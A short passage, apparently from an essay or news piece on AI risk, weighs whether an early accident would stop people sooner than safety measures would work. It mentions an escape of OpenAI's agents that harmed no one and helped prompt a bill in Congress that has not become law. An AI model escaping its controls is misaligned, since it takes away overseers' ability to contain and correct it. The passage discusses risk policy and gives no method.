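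Their conclusion therefore depends on whether an early accident is more likely to stop people than safety measures are to work. Nobody has good figures for either probability. The escape of OpenAI's agents killed no one, so it is only a mild test of how people respond to warnings. It did help produce a bill in Congress, which has not become law.
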